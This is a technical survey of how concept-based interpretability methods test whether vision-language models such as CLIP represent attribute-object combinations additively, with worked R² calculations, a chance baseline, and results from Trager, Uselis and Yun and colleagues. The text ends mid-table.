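# Do concept-based interpretability methods recover how vision-language models represent attribute-object combinations?

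## Attributes, objects and combinations in vision-language models

A vision-language model is a neural network that learns from images together with text. Some of these models match pictures with captions, and others write answers to questions about a picture. Both kinds recognise combinations of an attribute and an object, such as "ripe apple" or "red cube". Concept-based interpretability methods explain such abilities in terms people already use. For "ripe apple", they search the network for one part that represents "ripe" and another that represents "apple". The network may have no such parts, because it may have learned "ripe apple" as a single item. A method can report a part that the network lacks, or miss one that it has, even when the network scores highly on recognising these combinations.

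### How the models join images and text

Most of the evidence concerns CLIP, which OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a vector, called an embedding, and its text encoder turns a caption into an embedding in the same space. Training computes the cosine similarity between every picture and every caption in a batch of captioned pictures, then adjusts both encoders to raise each picture's similarity to its own caption and lower its similarity to the others. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular.

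The same comparison serves for classification. A user writes one prompt per candidate label, for instance "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the prompt whose embedding lies closest to that of the picture. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, write the rule as a probability:

p(text | image) = exp(u · v) / Σ exp(u′ · v)

Here v is the image embedding, u is the embedding of one prompt, and the sum runs over all candidate prompts u′. The prompt embeddings therefore act as the weights of a linear classifier, and obtaining them requires no labelled pictures. Given a picture of a red cube and the candidates "red cube", "blue cube", "red sphere" and "blue sphere", CLIP compares the picture with each whole phrase and never has to compare it with "red" alone.

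The generative model Qwen3-VL connects an image encoder to a language model. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the encoder computes features for small patches of the image, and a two-layer network compresses each two-by-two block of features into one "visual token". The language model takes these tokens and the words of the question as input and generates an answer. The encoder is SigLIP-2, which is related to CLIP. The older LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP image encoder (*Counting Circuits*, 2026). Findings about CLIP are therefore relevant to one component of these systems, but only loosely, because the Qwen team went on to train the encoder, two-layer network and language model together on about two trillion tokens.

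A generative model has no single vector for the image, so finding "red" with a concept-based method requires choosing a layer and a position. In Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors enter the language model's context like the embedding of any other token, and every later layer transforms them (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses synthetic pictures in which each object covers a four-by-four block of tokens, and computes sixteen directions for "red" at each layer, one for each position in the block. The vectors also depend on the prompt, so the same red square can register as more or less red when the question changes.

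### Primitive concepts, composite concepts and additive structure

A primitive concept is a single attribute or object, such as "red" or "cube", and a composite concept is a combination of them, such as "red cube". *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?* (Yun, Bhalla and colleagues, 2022) treats the two terms as relative. For birds, the composite concept is a species, and the primitive concepts include wing colour and bill shape.

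A concept direction is a vector in embedding space used to represent a concept. A concept activation measures how strongly that concept is present in an image. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2024) defines this activation as the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the concept direction.

Take red and blue cubes and spheres, one object to a picture. The embeddings have additive structure if one vector per primitive concept suffices to rebuild all four combinations:

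u(red cube) = u₀ + u(red) + u(cube)

and likewise for the other three, where u₀ is the average of all four embeddings. Trager and colleagues prove an equivalent condition that is easier to picture. The step from "blue cube" to "red cube" must be the same vector as the step from "blue sphere" to "red sphere", so that a change of colour moves the embedding in the same way whatever the shape. They also point out that the parts are not unique until one centres them. Anyone can add an arbitrary vector to both colours and subtract it from both shapes without altering a single sum. Requiring the colour vectors to sum to zero, and the shape vectors too, removes this freedom, with the result that "red" then means red relative to the other colours in the set. Stein and colleagues use a slightly looser definition, in which each part may carry a positive weight.

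When CLIP's text embeddings are additive, an image's score for "red cube" is the sum of a score for "red", a score for "cube" and a constant. Trager and colleagues show that colour and shape are then independent in the model's probabilities for any given image.

A conjunctive representation gives each attribute-object combination its own direction, which is not the sum of the directions for the attribute and the object. Trager and colleagues mention "green house", whose meaning differs from "green" plus "house". In the extreme case, the embeddings of the four coloured shapes would all be perpendicular, and the step from blue to red would point in a different direction for cubes than for spheres. Real embeddings can lie anywhere between this and exact additivity, so the useful measurement is how much of an embedding remains after subtracting the sum of its parts.

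### Ways of obtaining concept directions

The easiest way to get a direction for a concept such as "red" is to embed a prompt like "this is red" with the text encoder. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, collect evidence for a large vocabulary of concepts this way, but they warn that image and text embeddings have different geometries and are not interchangeable.

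With labelled images, one can instead find a concept's direction by averaging embeddings. Stein and colleagues use the mean embedding of all images of red objects as the direction for "red", and the mean over images of red spheres as the direction for "red sphere". Researchers often also subtract the mean over all images, which removes what all the images have in common. Most of the comparisons below use such directions as the reference.

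A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on embeddings to distinguish, for example, red objects from others. Its weight vector is also a concept direction. A probe uses whatever separates the labelled groups, which can include a cue that only co-occurs with redness in the training images.

Concept bottleneck models first map an image to concept activations, then use a simpler step to map those activations to a label. The original version learns the concepts from labels that people supply, while some later versions use concepts proposed by a language model. A post-hoc bottleneck leaves a trained model unchanged and projects its embeddings onto a set of concept vectors.

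Unsupervised decomposition finds directions using only the embeddings, and someone names them afterwards. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much the embeddings vary along each. Clustering methods such as k-means group similar embeddings and treat the centre of each group as a concept.

Dictionary learning looks for a set of directions, a few of which can be combined to reconstruct each embedding. Sparse autoencoders do the same with a small neural network. In the version that *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) describes for CLIP, a linear encoder followed by a function that sets negative values to zero produces the activations, and a linear decoder reconstructs the embedding from them. Researchers usually make the dictionary much larger than the embedding, hoping that each unit will represent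 one concept, but Peirone and colleagues cite recent work that casts doubt on whether this happens.

### Three questions behind one score

To conclude that a model recognises a red cube by combining "red" and "cube", we need to establish three separate facts: the model's embeddings have additive structure, the interpretability method has found the parts of that structure, and the model's output depends on those parts. Any of these can be false even if the model names the red cube correctly and the method reports one direction for "red" and another for "cube".

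Colour can be readable from embeddings that are not sums of a colour and a shape. In the extreme conjunctive case, the four embeddings are perpendicular and of length one. Averaging the two red ones gives a vector with a cosine of 0.71 to each red picture and 0 to each blue one, which looks like an excellent detector of red. Adding the averages for "red" and "cube" gives a vector with a cosine of 0.82 to the red cube and 0.41 to the red sphere and the blue cube, so the sum also picks out the right picture. Yet the best additive approximation leaves a third of the variation among the four embeddings unexplained. The size of this remainder would reveal that the additive structure is missing, while classification accuracy would not.

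If the embeddings are exactly additive, and the colour and shape steps are perpendicular and equally long, the four points form a square. Their variance is the same along every direction in the square's plane, so PCA can return a diagonal as easily as a side. It may return the diagonal from the blue sphere to the red cube, which represents neither colour nor shape alone. It would then be wrong to conclude that the model "has no concept of red", because the embeddings do have a separate colour direction.

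A model's embeddings may contain information that its output does not depend on. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports an example involving binding, the pairing of each attribute with its own object in scenes with several objects. Linear probes could recover the pairings from CLIP's image embeddings and from its text embeddings, but CLIP made poor use of them when matching images to text.

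The output may also depend on the wrong concept. Yun and colleagues sketch a classifier that identifies a red-winged blackbird from concept activations. The vision-language model assigns the background's colour to the wings, and the classifier has learned to use "green" as evidence for the species. It gives the right species as long as the background is green, but the wrong one when given the bird's true colours. The same error could occur with a red cube that always stood on the same grey floor in training. Detecting it requires changing the activation for "red" or "grey" and checking whether the answer changes.

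Success on combinations that were missing from the training data is better evidence than success on familiar ones, since a model cannot have memorised them. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that, under standard training and a set of requirements drawn from practice, a model that generalises in this way must represent concepts linearly and along perpendicular directions. If those requirements hold, generalisation would show that the model has this structure, but not that a given interpretability method has found it. It is also in some doubt whether CLIP generalises in this way, as the same paper cites work from 2024 in which CLIP models fell short on unlikely attribute-object pairs.

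### The labelled datasets

The quality of the labels limits the quality of the reference directions, and it varies greatly across the three datasets that recur in this literature.

CLEVR contains synthetic scenes of simple solids. Stein and colleagues use a subset with one object per picture, in three shapes (sphere, cube, cylinder) and three colours (red, green, blue), which makes six primitive concepts and nine composite ones. The labels are exact because a program drew the pictures from them. Every colour occurs with every shape, so one can compare the change from blue to red across all three shapes. These properties make CLEVR the best of the three datasets for checking a method. However, red looks much the same on a cube and on a sphere, so CLEVR is a poor guide to harder attributes such as ripeness, which looks different on a banana and on a tomato.

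The Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB) has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and Caltech (2011) lists 312 binary attributes for each image, such as a particular throat colour or wing shape. This many attributes leaves fewer visible properties unlabelled. Because the annotations are inconsistent, Yun and colleagues follow the common practice of taking a majority vote within each species and giving every bird of that species the same attributes. A female red-winged blackbird, which is streaky brown, can therefore be labelled with the male's red shoulder. The vote also makes it impossible to vary an attribute such as wing colour while holding the species fixed. Caltech warns that networks trained on pictures from the photo site Flickr may already have seen some of the test images, and the same concern applies to models like CLIP that learn from the web.

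MIT-States is the usual source of everyday combinations. Isola, Lim and Adelson built it for *Discovering States and Transformations in Image Collections* (2015) by typing phrases such as "cooked fish" or "mossy branch" into an image search engine and keeping up to 50 results for each. The version in common use has about 53,000 images, 115 attributes and 245 objects (the original paper lists 249 nouns). The collection is usefully varied, but its labels are weak, especially for attributes. Human checkers removed pictures that did not show the noun, but for most of the collection nobody confirmed the adjective. Isola and colleagues also paired each noun with only about nine adjectives, because most other pairings would be meaningless, and the standard benchmark uses 1,962 of the 28,175 possible pairs, or 7%. Most "ripe" images therefore show fruit, so a direction found by averaging them may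 partly represent fruit rather than ripeness.

Each image is also labelled with a single attribute. Isola and colleagues acknowledge that a fish can be both sliced and raw, but assume one dominant state for simplicity. Yun and colleagues note that an image labelled "red apple" may also show a ripe or round apple. A method that reports "ripe" for a ripe apple labelled "red" is correct, but a score computed from the labels counts it as an error.

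## Estimating reference directions from labelled combinations

In a complete grid such as the CLEVR subset, one can average embeddings to get a reference direction for each colour and shape, then add the colour and shape directions to see how much of each embedding they account for.

### Averaging over a complete grid

The procedure has five steps.

1. Compute an embedding for every combination. If a combination has several pictures, average their embeddings, so that differences in lighting or background largely cancel.
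2. Compute the mean over all combinations and subtract it from each embedding.
3. For each colour and each shape, average the centred embeddings of all the combinations that have it. The direction for "red" is the mean over the red cube, the red sphere and the red cylinder.
4. Rebuild each combination by adding its averages, for example "red" plus "cube".
5. Measure how closely the rebuilt embeddings match the centred originals:

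R² = 1 − Σ ‖embedding − rebuilt embedding‖² / Σ ‖embedding‖²

Both sums run over all combinations. R² is 1 if the sums reproduce every embedding exactly, and 0 if they account for none of the variation.

Averaging isolates colour because the grid is complete. If the embeddings are additive, the mean over the red combinations contains the vector for "red" plus an equal share of every shape vector. The centred shape vectors sum to zero, so only "red" remains. If the embeddings are not additive, the same averages still give the additive approximation with the least squared error, as Trager and colleagues prove by setting the derivatives of that error to zero. Statisticians call this calculation an analysis of variance, the averages "main effects", and the remainder the "interaction".

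The guarantee depends on every combination appearing equally often. If some are missing or over-represented, plain averages mix the attributes, and one has to fit all the directions jointly by least squares. When each combination has only one photograph, the remainder also includes everything peculiar to that photograph. With several photographs per combination, one can estimate this photograph-specific part separately.

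### A worked example

Suppose that a model represents four coloured shapes with three numbers each, where e is a number we can vary:

| Combination | Embedding | Sum of averages | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cube | (1, 1, e) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, e) |
| red sphere | (1, −1, −e) | (1, −1, 0) | (0, 0, −e) |
| blue cube | (−1, 1, −e) | (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, −e) |
| blue sphere | (−1, −1, e) | (−1, −1, 0) | (0, 0, e) |

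The overall mean is zero, so the embeddings are already centred. The average of the two red embeddings is (1, 0, 0), and the average of the two cubes is (0, 1, 0). Their sum, (1, 1, 0), reproduces the red cube except for the third coordinate. Each embedding has squared length 2 + e² and each remainder has squared length e², so

R² = 1 − e² / (2 + e²) = 2 / (2 + e²)

The third coordinate is conjunctive. It has one sign for the red cube and the blue sphere and the opposite sign for the red sphere and the blue cube, so neither colour nor shape alone predicts it. Averaging over colour or shape cancels it, because each colour and each shape occurs once with each sign.

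With e = 0, the four points form a square and R² is 1. With e = 1, all four points are equally far apart, as in the extreme conjunctive case, and R² falls to 2/3. With e = 2, it is 1/3. Only R² detects the conjunctive part. For every value of e, a classifier that reads the first coordinate identifies the colour correctly, and the averages for "red" and "cube" are exactly perpendicular.

### The score to expect by chance

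Four embeddings that share no parts still get an R² of 2/3, because an additive fit to a small grid has almost as many free vectors as there are embeddings to reproduce. The expected score for a model without shared parts comes from a short calculation made for this report, not from the papers.

Let there be k attributes with n values each, and let each of the nᵏ combinations have its own random vector, drawn independently from one distribution. Centring leaves nᵏ − 1 vectors free to vary. The additive fit has n − 1 free vectors per attribute, since the centred directions for each attribute sum to zero, and therefore k(n − 1) in total. Random vectors favour no particular pattern across the grid, so on average the fit captures its proportionate share of the variation:

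expected R² = k(n − 1) / (nᵏ − 1)

For a 2×2 grid this is 2/3, as in the example with e = 1. For a 3×3 grid, such as the nine combinations in CLEVR, it is 4/8 = 0.5, so an R² of 0.6 there would be weak evidence of additive structure. The value is much lower for larger grids, at 0.18 for ten colours and ten shapes and about 0.01 for a complete grid of the 115 attributes and 245 objects in MIT-States. Any result can be checked by shuffling the embeddings among the combinations and recomputing R² many times. The average over shuffles equals the value from the formula, and the spread shows how unusual the real score is.

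In a 3×3 grid, the averages for "red" and "cube" both include the red cube's embedding, with a weight of 1/3. This overlap would make the averages positively correlated, but subtracting the overall mean cancels the correlation exactly. Centred averages from different attributes are therefore uncorrelated in expectation, even when every combination has an unrelated vector. Perpendicular colour and shape directions are evidence of composition only if R² also exceeds its chance level.

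### Ideal words in CLIP's text embeddings

Trager and colleagues averaged CLIP's text embeddings and named the resulting vectors "ideal words". They embedded the prompt "an image of a [attribute] [object]" for every attribute-object pair, then averaged over all objects to get the vector for an attribute, and over all attributes to get the vector for an object.

The ideal word for "green" differs from the embedding of the word "green" because it depends on how "green" combines with the objects in the set. The team illustrated this with the image generator Stable Diffusion. They computed the overall mean and the ideal words from five colours and four objects, then replaced the representation of the prompt "a photo of a green house" with the sum of the mean, "green" and "house". In the resulting pictures, "green" simply meant the colour. When they computed "green" from the house prompts alone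 and amplified it, the pictures looked more like greenhouses. Averaging over the four objects had removed the meaning that "green" takes on when combined with "house".

If CLIP's text embeddings are additive, colour and shape are independent in its probabilities for any given image, so assuming that the object is a cube doesn't change the probability that it is red. The converse also holds if the image embeddings span the whole space.

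Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this independence is a strict condition, and they examine two weaker ones. The first is that, for a particular image, the most probable colour is the same whichever shape one assumes, and likewise for shape. Replacing the text embeddings with their additive approximations then leaves the prediction for that image unchanged, so ideal words can classify as well as the original prompts even when the embeddings are far from additive. The second condition is that the whole ranking of colours is independent of shape, and vice versa, for images in every direction of the embedding space. In that case, the text embeddings must be exactly additive.

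The classification experiments used CLIP ViT-L/14 on MIT-States and on UT-Zappos, a set of shoe photographs covering 12 shoe types and 16 finer properties. The team compared three sets of candidate labels: a prompt for every attribute-object pair, separate prompts for attributes and objects ("real words"), and ideal words. The figures are percentages of test images that CLIP labelled correctly.

| Dataset | Candidate labels | Pair | Attribute | Object |
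|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | every pair | 7.7 | 16.2 | 47.8 |
| MIT-States | real words | 10.0 | 19.3 | 49.3 |
| MIT-States | ideal words | 11.5 | 21.4 | 50.8 |
| UT-Zappos | every pair | 12.4 | 17.1 | 55.7 |
| UT-Zappos | real words | 8.4 | 10.3 | 51.0 |
| UT-Zappos | ideal words | 10.8 | 19.2 | 55.3 |

Ideal words did better than real words on every measure, which suggests that averaging the embeddings of pair prompts gives better reference directions than embedding single words. On MIT-States, ideal words also did better than the full set of pair prompts, using 360 vectors instead of 28,175. On UT-Zappos, the pair prompts were slightly better on pair accuracy, so averaging may discard some useful information about shoes. The low scores limit what one can conclude. Every pair was a candidate, although few occur in the test images, and many MIT-States attribute labels are unreliable.

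Two further experiments tested whether averaging can separate one property from another. One used the Waterbirds dataset, where the background can mislead a classifier distinguishing waterbirds from landbirds. The team combined each bird prompt with several background prompts and averaged the results. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 45.3% to 64.6%, though a more complex published method reached 68.8%.

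The second experiment used image averages to search DeepFashion2, a dataset of clothing photographs, for particular garments. To find a specific shirt in a described scene, the team took the text embedding of a caption containing "shirt", subtracted the mean image embedding of shirts, and added the mean image embedding of five photographs of the target shirt. Searches were scored higher when the correct image ranked nearer the top of the results. This method scored 37.0, compared with 28.4 for a method that trains a new word for each garment. Without subtracting the mean for shirts, the score fell to 22.1. A difference between two image averages can therefore be useful in text space, even though CLIP's image and text embeddings are poorly aligned.

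#### How much of the structure comes from the wording

Trager and colleagues also measured how far the text embeddings are from additive. The average squared distance between an embedding and its additive reconstruction was 0.23 on MIT-States and 0.16 on UT-Zappos, compared with 0.78 and 0.58 between pairs of embeddings. The reconstruction distances were smaller for a text encoder with random weights (0.04 and 0.10), from which Trager and colleagues conclude that embeddings are already compositional before training.

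The random encoder also places all its embeddings close together, with average squared distances of only 0.10 on MIT-States and 0.14 on UT-Zappos. As a fraction of the average squared distance, its remainders are larger than the trained encoder's, at 0.40 against 0.29 on MIT-States and 0.71 against 0.28 on UT-Zappos. We cannot safely convert these figures to R², because the random encoder's reported remainder on UT-Zappos is 0.10, and the variance of its embeddings is only about 0.07 (half the average squared distance). The best additive fit cannot leave more than the variance unexplained.

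Even a random encoder should produce some additive structure, because "red car" and "red house" share a word. Trager and colleagues therefore also plotted embeddings of words with no repeated parts, such as "king", "queen", "man" and "woman". These formed a parallel arrangement with the trained encoder but not with the random one, so training adds structure based on meaning. They also found larger remainders for sets of phrases that included idioms, such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple", than for sets of ordinary phrases. Text embeddings can therefore show how CLIP handles phrases, but learning how it represents pictures requires averaging image embeddings.

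### Why stable generalisation requires additive structure

The most general argument for expecting additive structure in image embeddings comes from Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They consider an encoder that stays fixed while someone trains a linear classifier for each attribute, using only some of the combinations. They then set three requirements for compositional generalisation:

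- **Divisibility:** for every combination, some point in the embedding space makes the classifiers output it.
- **Transferability:** classifiers trained on any permitted subset of combinations are correct on all combinations.
- **Stability:** classifiers trained on different permitted subsets assign the same probabilities to every input.

For attributes with two values, they prove that these requirements force the embeddings to be additive, with the difference vectors for different attributes perpendicular to each other. The permitted subsets either contain just over half of all combinations or consist of one combination and every combination that differs from it in one attribute. With red and blue cubes and spheres, both rules allow any three of the four combinations, and the proof is easy to follow.

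When a colour classifier is trained on the red cube, the blue cube and the blue sphere, gradient descent with the usual cross-entropy loss converges towards the boundary with the widest margin between the two colours. The red cube is the only red example, so it must lie at the edge of the margin. Stability requires the boundary to be the same for all permitted subsets, and each of the four combinations is the only example of its colour in at least one of them. All four embeddings must therefore lie at the edge of the margin, so the colour score does not depend on shape. By the same reasoning, the shape score does not depend on colour.

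When the training set is the red cube, the blue cube and the blue sphere, the widest-margin boundary between red and blue is perpendicular to the shortest line from the red cube to the segment joining the two blue objects. If that line ended partway towards the blue sphere, moving along it from red to blue would make the shape score less cube-like. Training on the red cube, the red sphere and the blue cube instead gives the same boundary, so the shortest line from the blue cube to the segment joining the two red objects must have the same length and the opposite direction. If this second line ended partway towards the red sphere, moving along it from blue to red would also make the shape score less cube-like. Moving in a direction and moving back the same distance cannot both make the score less cube-like, so neither line can end partway, and both must join the red cube to the blue cube.

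The step from red cube to blue cube is therefore perpendicular to the colour boundary, and its length equals the margin width. The same holds for the step from red sphere to blue sphere, so the two steps are the same vector, which is the condition for additive structure. The shape score does not change along the colour step, and shape steps are perpendicular to the shape boundary, so colour and shape steps are perpendicular to each other.

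The worked example shows the effect of deviating from this arrangement. By a calculation made for this report, a widest-margin colour classifier trained on any three of the example's four embeddings classifies the fourth correctly when e² is below 1/2, which corresponds to an R² above 0.8, and incorrectly when e² is above 1/2. With e = 1, for instance, it labels an unseen red sphere blue. The threshold of 0.8 is specific to this example. A small conjunctive part therefore violates stability, because the boundary moves when a different combination is missing, but it does not reduce accuracy.

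Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse for two-valued attributes: additive embeddings with perpendicular differences are sufficient for this kind of generalisation. Many real attributes have more than two values, and for these they test a natural extension of the result. The theorem's relevance to CLIP also depends on its other assumptions. It requires linear classifiers, because a more flexible one could memorise a separate answer for each combination. It also requires the encoder to stay fixed while the training subset changes, but CLIP's encoder is trained on a single dataset and isn't retrained on every permitted subset.

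The authors describe exact stability as an idealisation, but the conclusion depends on it. When they drop this requirement, they construct sets of embeddings from which linear classifiers recover every attribute perfectly, even though R² is as low as 0.32.

### How additive trained encoders are

Real encoders may not satisfy the theorem's requirements, so Uselis and colleagues measured how closely the encoders' embeddings match its conclusion. They tested several versions of CLIP and SigLIP, together with DINO models, which learn from images alone. Three of their datasets contain every combination of the attribute values they cover. dSprites has simple shapes with six varying attributes, MPI3D has photographs of objects with seven, and PUG-Animal has rendered animals whose background, size and texture vary.

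#### Projection and whitening

Their R² includes two adjustments. First, they train linear classifiers for all the attributes and project each embedding onto the space spanned by the classifiers' weight vectors. This removes information about anything other than the labelled attributes.

The second adjustment is whitening, which rescales the projected embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. Without it, a single dominant attribute can produce a high score. The authors illustrate this with artificial embeddings that vary strongly with one attribute and contain no information about a second. Whitening lowers their R² from 0.991 to 0.564. Exactly additive embeddings score 1 either way.

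Projection and whitening both change what the score means, as the worked example shows. Classifiers trained on all four combinations use only the first two coordinates, so projection deletes the conjunctive coordinate and R² becomes 1 for every value of e. Whitening alone would make the conjunctive coordinate as large as the other two, giving an R² of 2/3 for every nonzero e. R² after projection and whitening measures whether the part of the embedding that linear classifiers use is additive, so a model can score highly even if the rest of its embedding has a large conjunctive part.

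#### Scores and generalisation

The trained encoders scored about 0.4 to 0.6. A CLIP-type encoder with random weights scored 0.12 to 0.42, depending on the dataset, and every trained model scored higher than this baseline on every dataset. Additive structure is therefore present but incomplete. On the dataset where the baseline reached 0.42, training added at most about 0.18.

The chance formula gives less than 0.01 for all three grids, but it does not apply directly to these scores. The projection uses labels to choose directions in which the attributes are easy to read, which favours additive structure. Even with random weights, an encoder gives similar embeddings to similar pictures, so its embeddings are not independent random vectors. The random encoder is a fairer baseline than the formula because its embeddings go through the same projection and whitening.

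The authors then asked whether more additive encoders generalise better. They trained a linear classifier for each attribute on 10% of the combinations and tested it on unseen combinations. Encoders with a higher R² were more accurate in all three datasets. The relationship held for training shares from 0.1% to 99.9%, though it flattened where accuracy was close to its maximum. The random encoder had a low R² and low accuracy.

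They repeated the test with text prompts as classifiers on PUG-Animal and on ImageNet-AO, whose images are each labelled with an adjective and a noun. ImageNet-AO is closer to everyday attributes such as "ripe", but its 3,243 images can't cover all 6,400 combinations of its 80 adjectives and 80 nouns, so they estimated the directions by least squares. The relationship between R² and accuracy held again, but it was weaker for individual images, some of which were labelled wrongly despite a high R² or correctly despite a low one.

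Even with the theorem, this correlation does not show that additive structure causes the generalisation. The same classifiers determine the accuracy and the space used to compute R², so poor classifiers could lower both numbers. Larger or better-trained encoders may also score higher on both for reasons unrelated to additive structure. A causal test would require changing the structure in one encoder while keeping everything else the same.

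The authors also examined what remains after subtracting the additive part. The remaining variation was spread over many directions, with none dominant, and they interpret this as a lack of structure. However, a model with a separate, unrelated direction for each combination would produce the same pattern. The result rules out a few large conjunctive directions, like the third coordinate in the example, but it does not rule out many small ones.

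#### Angles between attributes

To test whether directions from different attributes were perpendicular, Uselis and colleagues centred the averages for each attribute and computed the absolute cosine between each such pair of directions. They used the original embedding space, without projection or whitening. The mean absolute cosine was about 0.09 to 0.12 for the trained encoders and 0.32 for the random one.

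Training clearly changes the angles, but composition is only one possible reason. The cosine would fall in the same way if training only spread the embeddings over more dimensions, because random vectors have a mean absolute cosine of 0.32 in six or seven dimensions and 0.10 in about sixty. The chance calculation also predicts uncorrelated averages for a model without shared parts, so these angles add little to the evidence from R².

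The authors contrast this figure with the similarity between directions for the same attribute, such as two sizes, which was about 0.53 to 0.55. Part of that contrast follows from centring, which makes the directions for each attribute sum to zero. If an attribute has two values, their directions are opposite and have an absolute cosine of 1. If it has three values with directions of equal length, each pair has an absolute cosine of 0.5. Several attributes in these datasets have only two or three values. In ImageNet-AO, with 80 values per attribute, this effect almost disappears and the contrast is much smaller. For one CLIP model, the mean similarity was 0.10 between nouns, 0.14 between adjectives, and 0.07 between a noun and an adjective.

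#### Attributes that need more than one direction

An attribute with many values can need only a few independent directions. In one CLIP-type model, the averages for the six sizes in dSprites lie almost on a straight line, so a single direction represents size well. The averages for orientation form a curve in a plane, so orientation needs at least two directions. Attributes with unordered values, such as the animal in PUG-Animal, generally need more, possibly because each value is a combination of simpler properties. A method that reports several directions for "orientation" or "animal" may therefore be correct, and its directions should be compared with the whole space that the averages span.

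## Testing whether a classifier relies on the right attributes and objects

An encoder can represent "red" and "cube" additively while the classifier on top of it uses something else in the picture. Yun and colleagues test for this with a method they call Compositional Concept Mapping. They train a small classifier to recognise combinations from a vision-language model's scores for attributes and objects. They then replace those scores with the true attributes and objects and check whether the classifier still gives the right answer.

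### The procedure

The first step is to collect concept activations. The researcher writes a prompt for each primitive concept on a fixed list, such as "this is ripe" or "a photo of bird whose bill shape is needle", and the vision-language model scores how well each prompt matches the image. For MIT-States, this gives 360 scores per image, one for each attribute and each object.

The second step is to train a linear classifier, the composition model, to predict the composite concept from these numbers. If e₁, …, e_N are the activations, the score for a composite concept q is

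score(q) = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_N e_N

where each composite concept has its own weights, and the highest score wins. An ideal composition model would give "ripe apple" positive weights on "ripe" and "apple" and a weight of zero on the other 358 concepts.

Some of the test combinations in MIT-States have no training images from which to learn weights, so Yun and colleagues compute a combination's weights from the text embedding of its name. They do this with linear layers that they train on the combinations that do have images.

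The third step is the intervention. Let H_pred be the composition model trained on the predicted activations, e_pred. A second composition model, the oracle H_true, learns from the true values, e_true, which are 1 for every primitive concept in the image's label and 0 for the rest. If M stands for accuracy or another test score, the two measures are

usefulness = M(H_pred(e_pred))

interpretability gap Δ = M(H_true(e_true)) − M(H_pred(e_true))

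A small gap means the rule learned from the model's activations works almost as well as the oracle's rule on the ground truth. Yun and colleagues used this indirect test because checking each activation separately would require labels for every visible attribute, which few datasets have.

The formula for Δ uses a full intervention, which replaces all the activations. A partial intervention sets only the true primitives to 1 and leaves the other activations as the model predicted them. When a classifier does better under partial than full intervention, Yun and colleagues infer that it was using concepts that don't belong to the combination.

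### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the test exposes the classifier that recognises a red-winged blackbird by its green background. The classifier chooses between two birds using three concepts, "red wing", "black body" and "green". Its learned weights for these concepts, in that order, are (0.3, 0.3, 0.5) for the red-winged blackbird and (0, 0.7, 0) for a plain black bird. The photograph shows a red-winged blackbird among green reeds, so the predicted activation for "green" is high.

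| Input to the classifier | Activations | Red-winged blackbird | Plain black bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | (0.4, 0.6, 0.9) | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Partial intervention | (1, 1, 0.9) | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| Full intervention | (1, 1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.70 |

With the predicted activations, the classifier identifies the correct bird, but 0.45 of its winning score of 0.75 comes from the "green" activation. Partial intervention leaves that activation in place, so the prediction stays correct, but full intervention removes it, and the classifier predicts the plain black bird instead.

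An oracle trained on true values might learn the weights (1, 0.5, 0) for the red-winged blackbird and (0, 1, 0) for the plain one. Given the true values (1, 1, 0), it scores the two birds 1.5 and 1, so it correctly chooses the red-winged blackbird. On this photograph, usefulness is therefore perfect and the gap is as large as possible.

### Results for CLIP, ViLT and ALBEF

Yun and colleagues tested three models that combine images and text in different ways. CLIP encodes images and text separately, ViLT processes image patches and words together from the first layer, and ALBEF encodes images and text separately, then merges them in later layers. All three models date from 2021, so the numbers below are for an early generation of vision-language models.

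On CUB, the score is accuracy over 200 species. On MIT-States, it is the area under a curve (AUC), because a classifier trained on some combinations tends to favour them over unseen ones. The evaluation adds a constant to the scores of all unseen combinations, tries 20 different constants, and plots accuracy on unseen combinations against accuracy on seen ones. A classifier that is always right has an AUC of 100. When both accuracies are modest, the AUC is much lower than either. For example, CLIP has an AUC of 6.9, with best accuracies of 34.0% on seen combinations and 27.9% on unseen ones.

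| Test | Input | CLIP | ViLT | ALBEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States (AUC) | own activations | 6.9 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| | partial intervention | 32.6 | 12.9 | 41.1 |
| | full intervention | 30.0 | 4.1 | 37.9 |
| CUB, all training data (accuracy, %) | own activations | 52.6 | 40.1 | 44.6 |
| | partial intervention | 32.9 | 19.3 | 30.2 |
| | full intervention | 8.0 | 9.2 | 7.6 |

The oracle scored 99.9% on MIT-States and 98.0% on CUB, so CLIP trails it by 69.9 points on MIT-States and 90.0 on CUB. Yun and colleagues conclude from gaps of this size that the models' primitive concepts are useful for recognition but not interpretable.

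Using the true values makes CLIP's classifier much worse on CUB, as in the blackbird example, but much better on MIT-States. The improvement suggests that the MIT-States classifier has learned a partly correct rule and that poor activations were limiting its performance. Yun and colleagues attribute the contrast to difficulty, since an MIT-States combination has only two primitives and a bird species has many.

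The improvement on MIT-States is less impressive than it looks because the true primitives contain the answer. Every image labelled "ripe apple" becomes the same list, with a 1 for "ripe", a 1 for "apple" and zeros elsewhere. The score therefore depends on how many combinations the classifier can name when given both parts, not on the pictures.

The CUB result also depends on the number of species. In a smaller task with five species and five training images of each, CLIP's accuracy fell from 87.3% with its own activations to 66.0% under full intervention, which is still well above the 20% expected by chance. The 8.0% accuracy with 200 species is also well above chance, which is 0.5%. The classifiers had therefore learned some correct associations between attributes and species, but too few to tell many similar species apart.

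### Checking the weights directly

Yun and colleagues also examined the weights. For a combination with k true primitives, they counted how many of its k largest weights belonged to those primitives.

| Dataset | What must match | CLIP | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
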